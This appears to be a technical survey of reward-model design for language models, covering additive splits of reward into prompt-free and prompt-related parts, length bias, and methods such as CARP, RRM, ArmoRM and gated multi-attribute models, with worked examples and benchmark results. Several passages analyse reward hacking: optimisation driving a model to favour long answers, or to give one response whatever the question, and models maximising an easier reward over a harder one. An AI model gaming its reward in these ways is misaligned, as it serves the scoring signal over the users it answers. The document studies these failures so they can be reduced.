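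Generalised additive independence keeps the amounts. Here the score is a sum over groups of factors, and the groups may overlap, so that factors which affect each other sit in one group. For just two factors, say correctness and length under prompt B, there are only two possibilities. Putting each in a group of its own gives a plain sum. Putting both in one group allows any reward whatever, including the one in which length earns 2 points in a correct lesson and costs 1 in a wrong one. With three factors the form becomes more useful. The running example has one group for correctness and another for prompt and length together:

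r = 3 × correctness + u(prompt, length)

where u is −1 for a long response to A, +2 for a long response to B and 0 for a short response to either. If length also interacted with correctness, we would add a group for those two, and correctness would no longer stand alone. The split into S(a) and C(x, b) is the special case in which no group contains both a feature from a and either the prompt or a feature from b.

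### What comparisons within one prompt allow

Preference data only give a separate order of responses for each prompt, so the theorems cannot be applied directly with the prompt as one more factor. That would require an order over pairs of prompt and response.

The theorem of Krantz and colleagues still applies to each order separately. If every feature is independent under every prompt, and its values have the same ranking under all of them, the choices fit a score

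r(x, φ) = gₓ(v₁(φ₁), …, vₙ(φₙ))

in which gₓ increases in every argument but may be a completely different function for each prompt x. If only some features pass, the score increases in those features once we fix the prompt and the remaining features. So a score that increases in certain features given the prompt is the most that rankings can establish. A neural network with non-negative weights on those features has this form by construction.

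Rankings cannot establish that a feature has the same weight under different prompts. Suppose the reward is 3 × correctness − length under prompt A and 3 × correctness + 2 × length under prompt B. Multiplying B's reward by ten gives 30 × correctness + 20 × length, which changes the weight of correctness under B from 3 to 30 but ranks every pair of responses the same way. To tell the two cases apart, we need to know how often raters choose the better response, and we need a formula such as Bradley-Terry to turn those frequencies into differences in reward. Without such a formula, the claim that correctness counts equally on every prompt has no meaning.

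Once gaps are available, testing for the split is simple in principle. A reward has the form f(x) + S(a) + C(x, b) exactly when any given change to the features in a produces the same gap for every prompt and every setting of the features in b. This condition is sufficient because, for a fixed reference setting a₀, the gap between a and a₀ depends only on a. We call that gap S(a), and the rest of the reward is r(x, a₀, b), which doesn't involve a. In the running example, making a wrong response correct adds 3 points in all four combinations of prompt and length, so correctness passes the test. If correct lessons gained more from length, so that the gap was 3 for short lessons and 6 for long ones, correctness would fail the test even though it always counts.

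### Why a split without restrictions is empty

Few features will pass a test that requires identical gaps. We could relax the test by letting a feature appear in both parts, with a universal effect in one and a contextual adjustment in the other. But if the adjustment can take any form, every reward can be split this way.

Suppose the weight of a feature φ never exceeds K in size, in either direction. Then we can write

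r = (r + Kφ) − Kφ

Raising φ by one unit changes the part in brackets by its weight plus K, which is never negative. So any reward with bounded weights can be written as a part that never decreases as the feature increases, in any context, minus a fixed penalty per unit of the feature. This holds whatever people prefer, so the existence of such a split is not evidence about their preferences.

In the running example K is 2, but smaller charges work too, and there are several ways to divide the effect of length:

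| Description | Universal weight of length | Adjustment under A | Adjustment under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brevity always counts | −1 | 0 | +3 |
| Length always counts | +2 | −3 | 0 |
| Length counts slightly | +0.5 | −1.5 | +1.5 |

In the first description, length always subtracts 1 point, and under B it also adds 3. The total is −1 under A and +2 under B, as in the other two descriptions. All three assign the same reward to every response, so no comparison of responses could be evidence for one over the others, and a language model would learn the same behaviour from each. Someone who read only the second column could conclude from the first row that people value brevity everywhere, and from the second row that they value length everywhere.

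A learned decomposition has the same freedom unless its designer removes it. Designers often do this by penalising large adjustments, but then the choice of penalty determines the universal weight. With equal numbers of A and B prompts, a penalty on the squared adjustments gives a universal weight of +0.5. A penalty on their absolute size is the same for every universal weight from −1 to +2, because the sizes of the two adjustments always add up to 3 in that range. With 80% B prompts, the squared penalty gives +1.4 and the absolute penalty gives +2. Any method that divides weights into a shared term and deviations, as Eldagla and colleagues did for users, needs such a convention.

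### The lowest weight

To give the split some content, we can require both parts to point the same way. Give the feature a constant weight c above 0 in the universal part, and call everything else the remainder:

r(x, φ) = c × φᵢ + R(x, φ)

A monotone split adds the requirement that raising φᵢ never lowers the remainder R in any context. The context can then add to the feature's universal weight but not subtract from it. This rules out the trick with K, because a universal weight of +2 can no longer be combined with an adjustment of −3 under A.

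Raising φᵢ by one unit changes r by wᵢ(x, φ) and the first term by c, so it changes R by wᵢ(x, φ) − c. This change is never negative if and only if c is at most the lowest weight over all contexts and feature values. A positive c therefore exists exactly when that lowest weight is above 0. With infinitely many contexts, there may be no lowest weight, and c can then be at most the greatest lower bound of the weights.

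| Feature | Weights | Largest constant part |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness in the running example | always 3 | 3 |
| Correctness when it interacts with length | 3 (short) to 6 (long) | 3 |
| Helpfulness in the product h × s | 0 to 1 | none |
| Length in the running example | −1 (A) and +2 (B) | none |

The second row fails the earlier test of identical gaps but passes this one. Its constant part is 3 × correctness, and its remainder includes 3 × correctness × length, which never falls when correctness rises. So a feature whose weight varies in size can still have a part that counts everywhere. Helpfulness in the third row is monotone but has no constant part, because its lowest weight is 0.

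Even a strictly monotone feature can lack a constant part. For example, if a prompt contains n separate questions and the reward for answering the first one correctly is 3/n, the weight is positive for every n but falls below any fixed positive number as n grows. In a finite collection of such prompts, the lowest weight is positive, but it shrinks whenever someone adds a prompt with more questions than any already in the collection.

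The constant c means that if two responses differ only by one unit of the feature, raters choose the one with more of it at least 1 / (1 + e^−c) of the time in every context. For c = 0.1, that is only about 52%. A single context in which raters reliably choose the response with less of the feature is enough to rule out a positive c. But c also depends on what raters can perceive. If raters cannot tell a correct proof from a flawed one on a specialist question, they choose each about half the time, and the fitted weight of correctness is close to 0 even if every rater wants the correct proof.

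Estimating a feature's lowest weight across prompts is much harder than estimating its average. If a feature reverses on 1% of prompts, a researcher who measures its weight perfectly on 100 random prompts will miss every reversal about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Reducing that to 5% takes about 300 prompts. Imperfect measurement can cause the opposite error. The lowest of many noisy estimates tends to be below the true lowest weight, so chance alone can produce apparent reversals.

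A statistical model's assumptions can also determine the answer. The estimate that length counts against a response in about one conversation in six relied on a bell curve for the variation in its weight. A bell curve has no lowest value, so under that model any feature whose weight varies at all has a negative weight in some conversations. A model that forces every weight to be positive would give the opposite answer from the same data. To test whether a feature has a constant part, a researcher needs a model that allows both answers and comparisons from the contexts where a reversal seems most likely.

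## Separating the reward for the response alone from the reward that needs the prompt

The tests described so far need a list of features, and someone has to choose that list. Another way to split a reward is by the inputs it needs. The prompt-free reward depends on the response alone, and the prompt-related reward is the part we can find only from the prompt and response together. Mao and colleagues write the total as

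r(x, y) = r₁(x, y) + r₂(y)

where r₁ is prompt-related and r₂ is prompt-free. Nobody has to decide in advance whether r₂ consists of length, tone, spelling or something without a name.

### The swapped-prompt test

The reason for this split is the test in which Mao and colleagues replaced each prompt with unrelated ones and the reward gaps barely changed. They ran it on QRM-Llama3-8B, a public reward model with 8 billion parameters, using two datasets it had been trained on.

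If a correct answer to "Is 91 prime?" scores 3 points higher than a wrong one, a careful rater should shrink that gap towards 0 when the prompt is changed to "How do I cook rice?", because neither answer is useful there.

The reward model may still be using the prompt despite this result, because both scores can fall together. If the rice question takes 5 points off each answer, the gap is still 3. A model can therefore detect that a response is off-topic and still rank two off-topic responses as if they were on-topic. Ordinary training data do little to train it otherwise, since both responses in a pair usually address the prompt. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026), a method for testing reward models as filters for training data, measured how far scores fell when responses were rescored under wrong prompts.

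The test also covers only one reward model, and random prompts are a crude probe. In *RMGAP*, each of four responses is the best one for a different prompt. A reward that ignored the prompt would always rank the four responses the same way, so it could do no better than guessing. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a more recent model, averages 70%, so it does use the prompt when different prompts require different responses.

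### Earlier remedies for length bias

Length was the first preference independent of the prompt that researchers tried to remove. In 2023 Shen and colleagues used a product of experts, in which the main reward model and a small model meant to absorb the effect of length jointly predict each choice. Multiplying their predictions amounts to adding the reward gaps they assign between the two responses. After training, they discard the small model and keep the main one, which was under less pressure during training to learn about length.

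ODIN (2024) puts two outputs on one network and trains one to correlate with length and the other not to. Only the second output is used to train the language model. In the running example, with equal numbers of A and B prompts, this would remove roughly the average length weight of 0.5. An output with weights of −1.5 under A and +1.5 under B has no overall correlation with length, so the part of the length weight that varies with the prompt can remain.

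RRM, also from 2024, doesn't require anyone to identify length as the problem beforehand. It adds artificial comparisons to the training data. In some, a response to the prompt beats a response written for a different prompt. In others, both responses were written for other prompts, and the label is a tie. The ties train the reward model directly to pass the swapped-prompt test. Mao and colleagues object that these mismatched pairs are hand-crafted and that training on them can disturb the preferences people actually expressed.

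### Finding the prompt-free gap

Their own method adds no comparisons. Preference data determine only the gap in reward between two responses, so the method splits that gap into a prompt-free gap c, which is the same for every prompt, and a prompt-related gap, which is the remainder.

The simplest choice for c would be an average over prompts. Mao and colleagues reject averaging with an extreme example. Suppose one response scores a million points on 0.1% of prompts and 0 on the rest, while another scores 0 on that 0.1% and 1 on the rest. The first averages 1,000 points and the second about 1, although the second is better on 99.9% of prompts. They blame the arbitrary zero point of each prompt's scores. The problem here is more that a few huge gaps can dominate a mean, since averaging the gaps between the two responses' scores would cancel the zero points and still favour the first response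 by about 999.

So they work with choices instead of points. Under the Bradley-Terry formula any gap gives a random label, which is 1 if a simulated rater picks the first response and 0 otherwise. The method uses four such labels:

- W comes from the full reward under a particular prompt.
- W̃ comes from the full reward's choice probability averaged over prompts, so it doesn't depend on any particular prompt.
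- Z comes from the prompt-related gap.
- Z̃ comes from the prompt-free gap c.

Mutual information measures how much knowing one label reduces our uncertainty about another, and it is 0 when the two are independent. The split has to satisfy two conditions:

MI(Z, W̃) = 0
MI(Z̃, W̃) = MI(Z̃, W)

The first requires the prompt-related label to carry no information about the prompt-free preference. The second keeps information about particular prompts out of the prompt-free label.

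A useless split also meets both conditions. If the prompt-related gap is +∞ for every pair and c is −∞, then Z is always 1 and Z̃ is always 0. Constants carry no information, so every quantity in the two conditions is 0. To rule this out, Mao and colleagues also require Z to have as much entropy as possible, meaning it must be as unpredictable as possible. A two-valued label reaches its maximum entropy, one bit, when each value has probability 1/2.

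They prove that the second condition holds automatically when c doesn't depend on the prompt, and that this rule satisfies the rest:

average over prompts x of σ(gap(x) − c) = 1/2

Here σ is the logistic function. Once we subtract c, someone who didn't know the prompt would give the two responses equal chances of winning. The proof shows that the rule reaches the maximum entropy, but over many pairs other choices reach it too. For instance, the average could be 0.4 for half the pairs and 0.6 for the other half, as long as this variation is unrelated to W̃. The rule is therefore partly a convention.

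The left side falls steadily as c rises, so a binary search finds the answer. The search starts with an interval wide enough to contain c, tries the midpoint, and keeps the upper half if the average is above 1/2 and the lower half otherwise. If two equally likely prompts give gaps of 3 and −1, then c = 1 leaves remainders of 2 and −2, and the resulting probabilities, 0.88 and 0.12, average 1/2. With two equally likely prompts, c is always the ordinary mean of the gaps.

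With three prompts, c need not equal the mean gap. Suppose the gaps are 6, 0 and 0, so their mean is 2. At c = 2 the probabilities are 0.98, 0.12 and 0.12, which average 0.41. The average has to be 0.5, so c must be lower. The search settles at about 1.08, where the probabilities are 0.99, 0.25 and 0.25. Raising the first gap from 6 to 60 would raise the mean to 20 but c only to 1.10, because the logistic function is already almost flat at 6.

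This resistance to extreme gaps has a cost. Suppose three responses have these rewards under three equally likely prompts:

| Response | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Q | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The prompt-free gap is 1.08 between P and Q and also 1.08 between Q and R. If each response had its own prompt-free score, the gap between P and R would be 2.16, but the rule gives 4.92. The rule assigns a prompt-free gap to every pair, but there may be no function r₂(y) whose differences equal those gaps. The additive formula therefore holds for pairs but not always for single responses. Mean gaps would add up correctly (2 + 2 = 4).

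### Which prompts to average over

The rule weights each prompt by how likely it is to have led to these two responses. By Bayes' rule, this weight is proportional to how common the prompt is times the probability of getting both responses from it. If the developers' own language model wrote the responses, the developers can compute that probability by multiplying the model's probabilities for the successive words. For other data, Mao and colleagues give the pair's own prompt a fixed weight p and divide the remaining weight equally among randomly drawn prompts.

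The choice of p strongly affects the result. Suppose the gap is 3 under the pair's own prompt and 0 under every other prompt. The prompt-free gap is 1.5 with p = 0.5 and about 2.8 with p = 0.9. With p = 1 it is the whole gap of 3, even though this reward model clearly uses the prompt. Mao and colleagues call this last case a pessimistic estimate, in which a preference seen under only one prompt counts as prompt-free because there is no other prompt to test it against.

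Exact probabilities would also often put nearly all the weight on the pair's own prompt, because a language model would almost never write a page on primality in reply to a question about rice. The fixed weight is a shortcut, but without it almost every preference between long, specific responses would look prompt-free.

### Training with the split

Mao and colleagues use c to decide which pairs to train on. At each step, they compute c for every pair in a batch, taking the chosen response's value minus the rejected response's, and split the results into a low cluster and a high cluster. They use a running average of the boundary between the clusters as the threshold. The reward model trains on the pairs below the threshold, and the rest return to the pool, where they can be reconsidered a limited number of times.

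If c is low or negative for a pair, the prompt-free reward doesn't favour the response people chose, so training on that pair can strengthen the model's use of the prompt or correct the prompt-free reward. If c and the prompt-related gap are both high, the model already predicts the choice and has little to learn. If c is high but the prompt-related gap is small, further training would mostly reinforce the prompt-free reward.

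The main test was RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model gives the better of two responses a higher score. The first two rows below use a 1-billion-parameter language model as the base, and all figures are averages over three runs.

| Training data | Ordinary training | Prioritised training | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length-biased pairs | 50.6% | 55.8% | |
| Pairs plus copies with reversed labels | 46.4% | 51.6% | 52.0% without the copies |
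| 300,000 standard pairs, Llama 8B | 72% | 82% | 77% for RRM |
| 300,000 standard pairs, Mistral 7B | 66% | 75% | 70% for RRM |

The length-biased data came from a public dataset, arranged so that people had chosen the longer response in 80% of pairs. Under ordinary training, the prompt-free gap rose quickly for those pairs and fell for the other 20%, as expected if the model was learning to reward length. Prioritised training kept the prompt-free gap near 0 for both groups while the prompt-related gap grew. But the improved model is still weak, since guessing scores 50% on RewardBench and the model's accuracy on the hard chat questions was only 31.1%.

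For the reversed-label data, Mao and colleagues copied half the pairs, added an instruction to each copied prompt to make the answer as short or as long as possible, and swapped the labels to match. The untreated model largely learned to prefer the responses that people had originally rejected, since length alone predicts the labels on the copies. On the RewardBench average, the treated model came within half a point of a model that never saw the copies. They explain that their method gives priority to the original pairs, which are harder to learn. We therefore can't tell from this average whether the treated model also learned to follow the length instructions.

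The gains on standard data are larger and matter more, and they carry over to choosing among a language model's responses. When each reward model picked the best of 32 responses, the treated model's picks won 48.3% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of open-ended instructions, and the untreated model's won 45.1%. Adjusted for length, the figures were 44.7% and 35.8%. The adjusted gain is almost three times as large, which suggests that much of the untreated model's success came from picking longer answers.

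Mao and colleagues say their main limitation is assuming that the two parts of the reward add together. Real reward models may combine them in another way, so Mao and colleagues don't use the prompt-related part as a score by itself. They argue that the priorities can still be right when the split is wrong, and they test this on a reward that multiplies relative length by a quality score. The quality score is 1.0 for the better response, 0.1 for the worse one, and 0.5 for both when the prompt favours neither.

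Suppose the chosen response has average length and the rejected one is twice as long. The reward gap is 1 × 1.0 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.8 under their own prompt and 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 under an unrelated one, so with equal weights c is 0.15. If the chosen response is the longer one, the gaps are 1.9 and 0.5, and c is 1.2. So c is lower for the pair that works against length bias, although neither number is a true component of the reward. In their simulation, most, but not all, pairs with a shorter chosen response had lower values of c.

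### Recovering the prompt from the response

*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a causal method, CARP, that measures the prompt-related part by how well one can guess the prompt from the response. It assumes that a response's internal representation is the sum of two independent parts, one from the prompt's intention and one from unrelated habits such as wordiness or flattery.

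A sparse autoencoder turns each response into a few active features, and a linear decoder uses these features to predict a language model's internal representation of the prompt. The decoder trains on 20,000 prompts with four responses each, three of them written by different language models. What the four responses have in common should reflect the prompt, and the differences among them should average out. The alignment score s is the squared error of the prediction, so a lower score means the response fits the prompt better.

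Lu and colleagues tested the decoder on 300 responses and on rewrites that kept the content but were longer or more flattering. The decoder's error was lower on the original 87.7% of the time. For a decoder trained on four times as many prompts, with one response each, the figure was 83.3%. But when they compared responses that people had chosen with ones they had rejected, the chosen response had the lower error only 48.7% of the time, which is no better than chance. Lu and colleagues see this as an advantage, because the score adds information that human labels don't contain. It also means that the score doesn't separate good on-topic answers from bad ones, and they acknowledge that it may reward on-topic answers that are false.

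The score enters training through the Bradley-Terry loss. Instead of the gap between the chosen and rejected responses, the loss uses

gap + k × (s_chosen − s_rejected)

Suppose the gap is 1. In ordinary training, the update is proportional to a factor of 0.27, which is 1 minus the predicted probability. If the chosen response fits the prompt better and the extra term is −1, the adjusted gap is 0 and the factor rises to 0.50. If it fits worse and the extra term is +1, the factor falls to 0.12. So the reward model learns more from choices that agree with the decoder than from choices that conflict with it.

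The reported settings are much stronger than this. For the 9-billion-parameter model, k is 64,000, so a difference of 0.001 in error shifts the gap by 64 points, when a gap of 3 already gives 95% confidence in the predicted choice. If such differences are common, CARP works almost like a filter that ignores most pairs whose chosen response fits the prompt worse and trains at full strength on the others.

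Refusals are a problem for this kind of filter. A response that declines to explain how to build a weapon reveals less of the prompt than one that explains it, so the refusal looks off-topic, and CARP would discount the choice that developers most want the model to learn. Lu and colleagues therefore switch the adjustment off and use ordinary Bradley-Terry training when the chosen response's error exceeds the rejected one's by more than 0.005, which happens in about 7% of pairs. Their smaller model's accuracy on safety questions was 79.1% with this threshold, compared with 65.7% with a threshold of 1.0 and 83.2% with no adjustment.

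On RewardBench as a whole, accuracy rose from 83.22% to 86.83% for the 9-billion-parameter model, ahead of RRM at 85.93%. Most of the gain came from reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 82.9% to 89.9%. Safety fell from 89.7% to 88.2%. The 2-billion-parameter model rose from 72.46% to 74.54% but stayed behind RRM at 75.51%. Lu and colleagues chose both k and the threshold based on RewardBench results, so these figures probably overstate the method's accuracy a little.

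Separate tests on rewritten responses support the claim about length. Given a longer and a shorter version of the same answer, the ordinary 9-billion-parameter model split its choices about 25 to 75, while CARP split them almost evenly. The ordinary model chose an on-topic answer over one that drifted off the subject half the time, and CARP did so 64% of the time.

Very short answers could still be a problem. The correct response to prompt A is "No", which fits thousands of questions. A decoder could hardly recover the prompt from that answer, but it could easily recover it from a long, wrong lesson on primality. Lu and colleagues found no correlation between alignment scores and length in the responses they examined, but that may not hold for one-word answers.

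CROME, from 2025, is a causal alternative that changes the data but not the loss. A language model lists the qualities that ought to matter for a given question and rewrites responses to improve or worsen one of them at a time. The reward model then learns from pairs that differ in one of these qualities and from ties between responses that differ only in style. CARP doesn't need such a list, but its notion of quality is much narrower, covering only how well a response fits the prompt.

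### Bias or quality

Mao and colleagues describe a large prompt-free gap as prejudice, and the other remedies also try to suppress the part of the reward that doesn't depend on the prompt. Some of it clearly is prejudice. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a later benchmark, reports that reward models lean slightly towards text from the language model they were built on. All the reward models in that comparison scored the same responses, so differences in response quality can't explain the lean.

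Some qualities make a response better or worse under any prompt. Bomb-making instructions count against a response whatever the user asked, so a reward model that has learned this should keep the same gap between a response that contains them and one that doesn't when we swap the prompt. The swapped-prompt test would count this correct behavior as a failure. RRM's ties are especially awkward here because they train the reward model to score two off-topic responses equally even if one is dangerous.

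The evidence on safety is mixed. Lu and colleagues found that RRM cut safety accuracy from 89.7% to 81.0% for the larger model and from 83.2% to 68.9% for the smaller one. Mao and colleagues found that RRM raised it from 67% to 75%, and that their own method raised it to 81%. The two groups used different base models and amounts of data, and Lu and colleagues had to modify RRM to handle ties, so these results don't show which effect is typical.

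Correctness doesn't inherently belong to either part. Suppose the prompt is equally likely to be "Is 91 prime?" or "Is 97 prime?" If correctness has weight 3, "No" scores 3 points higher than "Yes" under the first prompt and 3 points lower under the second. The prompt-free gap between the two responses is therefore 0, so the whole effect of correctness is prompt-related in this example.

Now suppose the responses are "91 is 7 × 13, so it isn't prime" and "91 has no divisors except 1 and itself, so it is prime". The first is true and the second false under any prompt, and a rater would favour the first wherever the subject came up, so most of the reward gap is now prompt-free. Correctness always counts and has the same weight in both cases, but how much of the question the response repeats determines whether it falls mostly in the prompt-free part or the part that needs the prompt. The prompt-free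 part can therefore leave out a feature that always counts, such as the correctness of a one-word answer, as well as include a length bonus.

The prompt-related part also contains bias. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) scored identical responses under pairs of prompts that differed only in a detail about race or gender. The reward was higher under the white version of a prompt, by 0.331 points for responses written for that version and by 0.153 for responses written for the black version. About 0.24 points of this is a constant advantage for the white prompts, which cancels when training compares responses to the same prompt. The remaining 0.09 points in each direction doesn't cancel. It rewards a language model for tailoring its answer to the user's race, and a method that strengthens the prompt-related part could strengthen this effect too.

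The reward also has a part that depends on the prompt alone, the f(x) that comparisons can't detect. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that this part can still carry information about quality. They used reward models to select the best 30% of responses from a pool covering many prompts, then repeated the selection after subtracting from each score the average score of other responses to the same prompt. The subtraction can't change the ranking within any prompt, but it lowered the average helpfulness of the selected responses for all six of their main reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

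### What optimisation does to a prompt-free part

Training under the drift penalty applies a factor of e^(r/β) to each response. If the reward is r₁(x, y) + r₂(y), this factor splits into e^(r₁/β) × e^(r₂/β). For a given response, the second factor is the same under every prompt, including prompts unlike any the raters saw.

Suppose a language model starts out equally likely to write a short or a long answer, and the prompt-free reward for length is 0.5, as in the running example. On an unfamiliar prompt, r₁ favours neither answer, so only the 0.5 remains. With β = 0.25, the odds of a long answer become e² to 1, or about 88%. With β = 0.1, which penalises drift less, the odds are e⁵ to 1, or more than 99%. On prompt A, where r₁ brings the total weight of length down to −1, the model trained with β = 0.25 would write a long answer only 2% of the time. So developers who checked only familiar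 prompts would see no length bias.

In an extreme case, a response's advantage in the prompt-free part of the reward is larger than any difference the prompt-related part can make. That response then gets the highest reward under every prompt, and strong enough training would make the model give it regardless of the question.

Choosing the best of several responses has a similar effect, because a larger set is more likely to contain a response that scores well for the wrong reason. In Mao and colleagues' experiments, going from the best of 4 to the best of 32 raised the length-adjusted win rate by 2.6 points with the ordinary reward model and by 6.2 points with the treated one. This is consistent with the ordinary model using more of the added choice to select for length, although they didn't design the comparison to test that.

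The same mechanism also spreads desirable behavior. If the prompt-free part of the reward penalizes dangerous instructions, the factor e^(r₂/β) makes such instructions less likely even on prompts that no rater considered. Shrinking the whole prompt-free part to remove a length bonus would also weaken that penalty.

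## Fixed attributes whose weights depend on the prompt

Another family of reward models scores a response separately on named attributes such as helpfulness, factuality and safety, then combines the scores into one reward. This can keep a length bonus separate from a penalty for dangerous instructions. The prompt can affect the scores, the weights that combine them, or both. If the weights are never negative, a higher score on an attribute can't raise the reward under one prompt and lower it under another.

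### One set of weights for every prompt

In *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) ask a language model 13 questions about each response, such as whether it is factually correct, gives enough detail or is too long. The model answers each question with a score from 1 to 10, where 10 is always best, so a response that isn't repetitive scores high on repetition. The researchers add response length as a fourteenth feature, rescale all the features to the same spread, and fit a logistic regression to people's choices between responses. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the reward as a weighted sum of the features, and each feature has the same weight for every prompt.

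Fixed weights look too rigid for the running example, but they can fit it if the scores take account of the prompt. Suppose the scores are 0 or 1 and the reward is

r = 3 × correctness + 2 × enough detail + 1 × not too long

| Response | Enough detail | Not too long | Points from these two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, under A | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Long, under A | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Short, under B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
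| Long, under B | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Length lowers the total by 1 point under A and raises it by 2 under B, as it should, although every weight is positive and constant. The dependence on context comes entirely from the scorer, which reads the prompt. Whether a real scorer would adjust its scores this way depends on how the question is worded. In Go and colleagues' version, the top of the detail scale is "very detailed", so the scorer might give a one-word answer to prompt A a low score for detail.

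Go and colleagues tested the method with two scorers, GPT-3.5 and the much smaller Flan-T5-XL. Each reward model picked the best of 16 responses, and the language model Claude 2 compared that pick with a random one of the 16. On a dataset of conversations with an assistant, the method's pick won 74% of the time with Flan-T5 as the scorer and 81% with GPT-3.5, though the GPT-3.5 result comes from a single run. The pick of an ordinary reward model built from Flan-T5 won 59% of the time. On a second dataset, the method with Flan-T5 won 58% of the time and the ordinary model 56%. An ordinary reward model trained on much more data reached 83% on the first dataset, so part of the method's advantage is that fitting 14 weights takes fewer comparisons than training a whole network.

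The method also held up better when the model had to choose among many responses. Go and colleagues treated a strong public reward model as the truth, trained each smaller model on its choices, and had the smaller model pick the best response from larger and larger sets. Across set sizes, the rank correlation between the smaller model's scores for its picks and their true scores was 0.93 on both datasets for the Flan-T5 version, but only 0.67 and 0.06 for the ordinary model.

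Go and colleagues' method still requires someone to write the 13 questions. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) finds features in the data automatically, and reports results comparable to theirs with the same number of features and better results with more.

### Weights that a gate sets

With fixed weights, only the scorer can take context into account. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) make the weights depend on the prompt as well. They argue that safety should dominate on prompts that easily trigger unsafe responses and matter much less on a maths problem. They build their model, ArmoRM, in two stages.

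The first stage freezes an ordinary reward model with 8 billion parameters and adds a linear layer that predicts 19 ratings from the model's internal representation of the prompt and response together. The ratings come from eight public datasets and include helpfulness, correctness, verbosity, safety and code readability. Wang and colleagues rescale all of them to between 0 and 1.

The second stage trains a gate, a small neural network whose input is the representation of the prompt before the response begins. It outputs 19 weights that don't depend on the response. A softmax function makes them all positive and makes them add up to 1, so the reward is a weighted average of the scores. The gaps between different responses' rewards are small, so Wang and colleagues multiply them by a learned scale β, which starts at 100, before applying the Bradley-Terry formula. *reward-lens* measured average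 gaps of 0.02 to 0.10 in ArmoRM and 4 to 10 in a single-score reward model. A developer who switched between these models but kept the same drift penalty would get a very different amount of training pressure.

Most of the 19 scores turned out to rise with verbosity, and a gate with positive weights would pass that bias on. Wang and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty from each score:

adjusted scoreᵢ = scoreᵢ − λᵢ × verbosity

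ArmoRM sets each λᵢ so that the adjusted score has no rank correlation with verbosity on one reference dataset. Taken literally, this rule sets λ to 1 for the verbosity score itself, which deletes it. With the other scores held fixed, the remaining weight on verbosity is minus the gate-weighted sum of the other λᵢ. Most scores rise with verbosity, and this weight is negative on any prompt where the gate favours those scores. In the running example, ArmoRM could easily count length against a response under A. Under B, the 2 points for length would have to come from another score that rises as a lesson gets longer, such as one for explanation. Because each λᵢ is the same for all prompts, the penalty removes only the average link with verbosity, as in ODIN.

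On RewardBench, the model did much better than the one it started from and almost as well as a model 40 times its size:

| Reward model | Overall | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 8 billion parameters | 83.6 | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 |
| ArmoRM, 8 billion parameters | 89.0 | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 |
| HelpSteer2, 340 billion parameters | 89.3 | 95.8 | 87.1 | 91.5 | 93.7 |

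Wang and colleagues attribute the gain to both the attribute scores and the gate. But they don't report a version with fixed weights, so the gain could come largely from the extra ratings, the verbosity penalty or the ten preference datasets used in the second stage. *reward-lens* offers indirect evidence that the gate has an effect. It measures how deep in the network the gap between two responses' scores reaches half its final size. In the single-score model this happens about 90% of the way through for nearly every pair, while in ArmoRM it happens earlier on average and varies much more from pair to pair. *reward-lens* attributes the variation to the gate, but the two models also differ in their training data.

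### Later gated models

Work since ArmoRM has mostly kept the weights non-negative and changed how a model learns them. *VRM* (2026) trains the weights towards a target, which it computes by standardising the attribute scores of the response people preferred and applying a softmax. If the preferred response has standardised scores of 1 for helpfulness, 1 for honesty and 0 for harmlessness, the target weights are 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16. This target ignores the rejected response. If that response was just as honest, honesty can't have decided the choice, yet its target weight is still 0.42.

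*Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) combines an overall score with attribute scores in one model. Adding the attribute scores reduced reward hacking on prompts unlike the training data, but a weak attribute scorer limited the performance of the whole system.

Other researchers keep the weights fixed and switch attributes on and off. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) adds three scores for a generated image, each with a weight of 1, and the prompt determines whether one of them counts. The equal weights worked consistently across two image models without tuning.

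One reason to prefer switches is that weights don't reliably set priorities during training. *GDPO* (2026) trained language models on a reward for correct answers and another for staying within a length limit. Models often maximised the easier reward at the expense of the harder one, and lowering the weight on length didn't reliably change this. Giving the length reward only when the answer was correct stopped models from rushing to meet the length limit early in training.

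*CONCUR* (2026) uses the same kind of gate across mathematics, coding, instruction following and writing, again with every weight set to 1. Its length reward is full up to a reference length for each prompt and falls to zero at twice that length. This handles prompt A, where the reference would be a single line. It can't supply the +2 for length under B, because a lesson that is too short still gets the full length reward. Another score would have to reward including the explanation that a short lesson leaves out.

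### What non-negative weights rule out

We can write the reward of a gated model as

r(x, y) = f(x) + g₁(x) × s₁ + … + gₙ(x) × sₙ, with every gᵢ(x) ≥ 0

where the sᵢ are the attribute scores. The weight of each score is gᵢ(x), which is never negative, so every attribute score is monotone by construction. The context can change its salience, but a sign reversal is impossible. This is an additive case of the form that the independence theorem allows within each prompt. A softmax gate makes every weight strictly positive but lets it come as close to 0 as the gate likes, so it doesn't guarantee any attribute a constant part across all prompts.

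What happens to the reversal of length in the running example depends on which scores the model has. Correctness has weight 3 throughout.

| Scores for length | Weights under A | Weights under B | Effect of length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0 | 2 | 0 under A, +2 under B |
| Detail (= length) and brevity (= 1 − length) | 1 and 2 | 2.5 and 0.5 | −1 under A, +2 under B |
| Suits the prompt | 1 | 2 | −1 under A, +2 under B |

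With a plain length score, the model can't represent the reversal. Even with more data on prompt A, the closest it can get to −1 there is 0, so it predicts that raters choose between the short and long correct answers at random, when they choose the short one 73% of the time.

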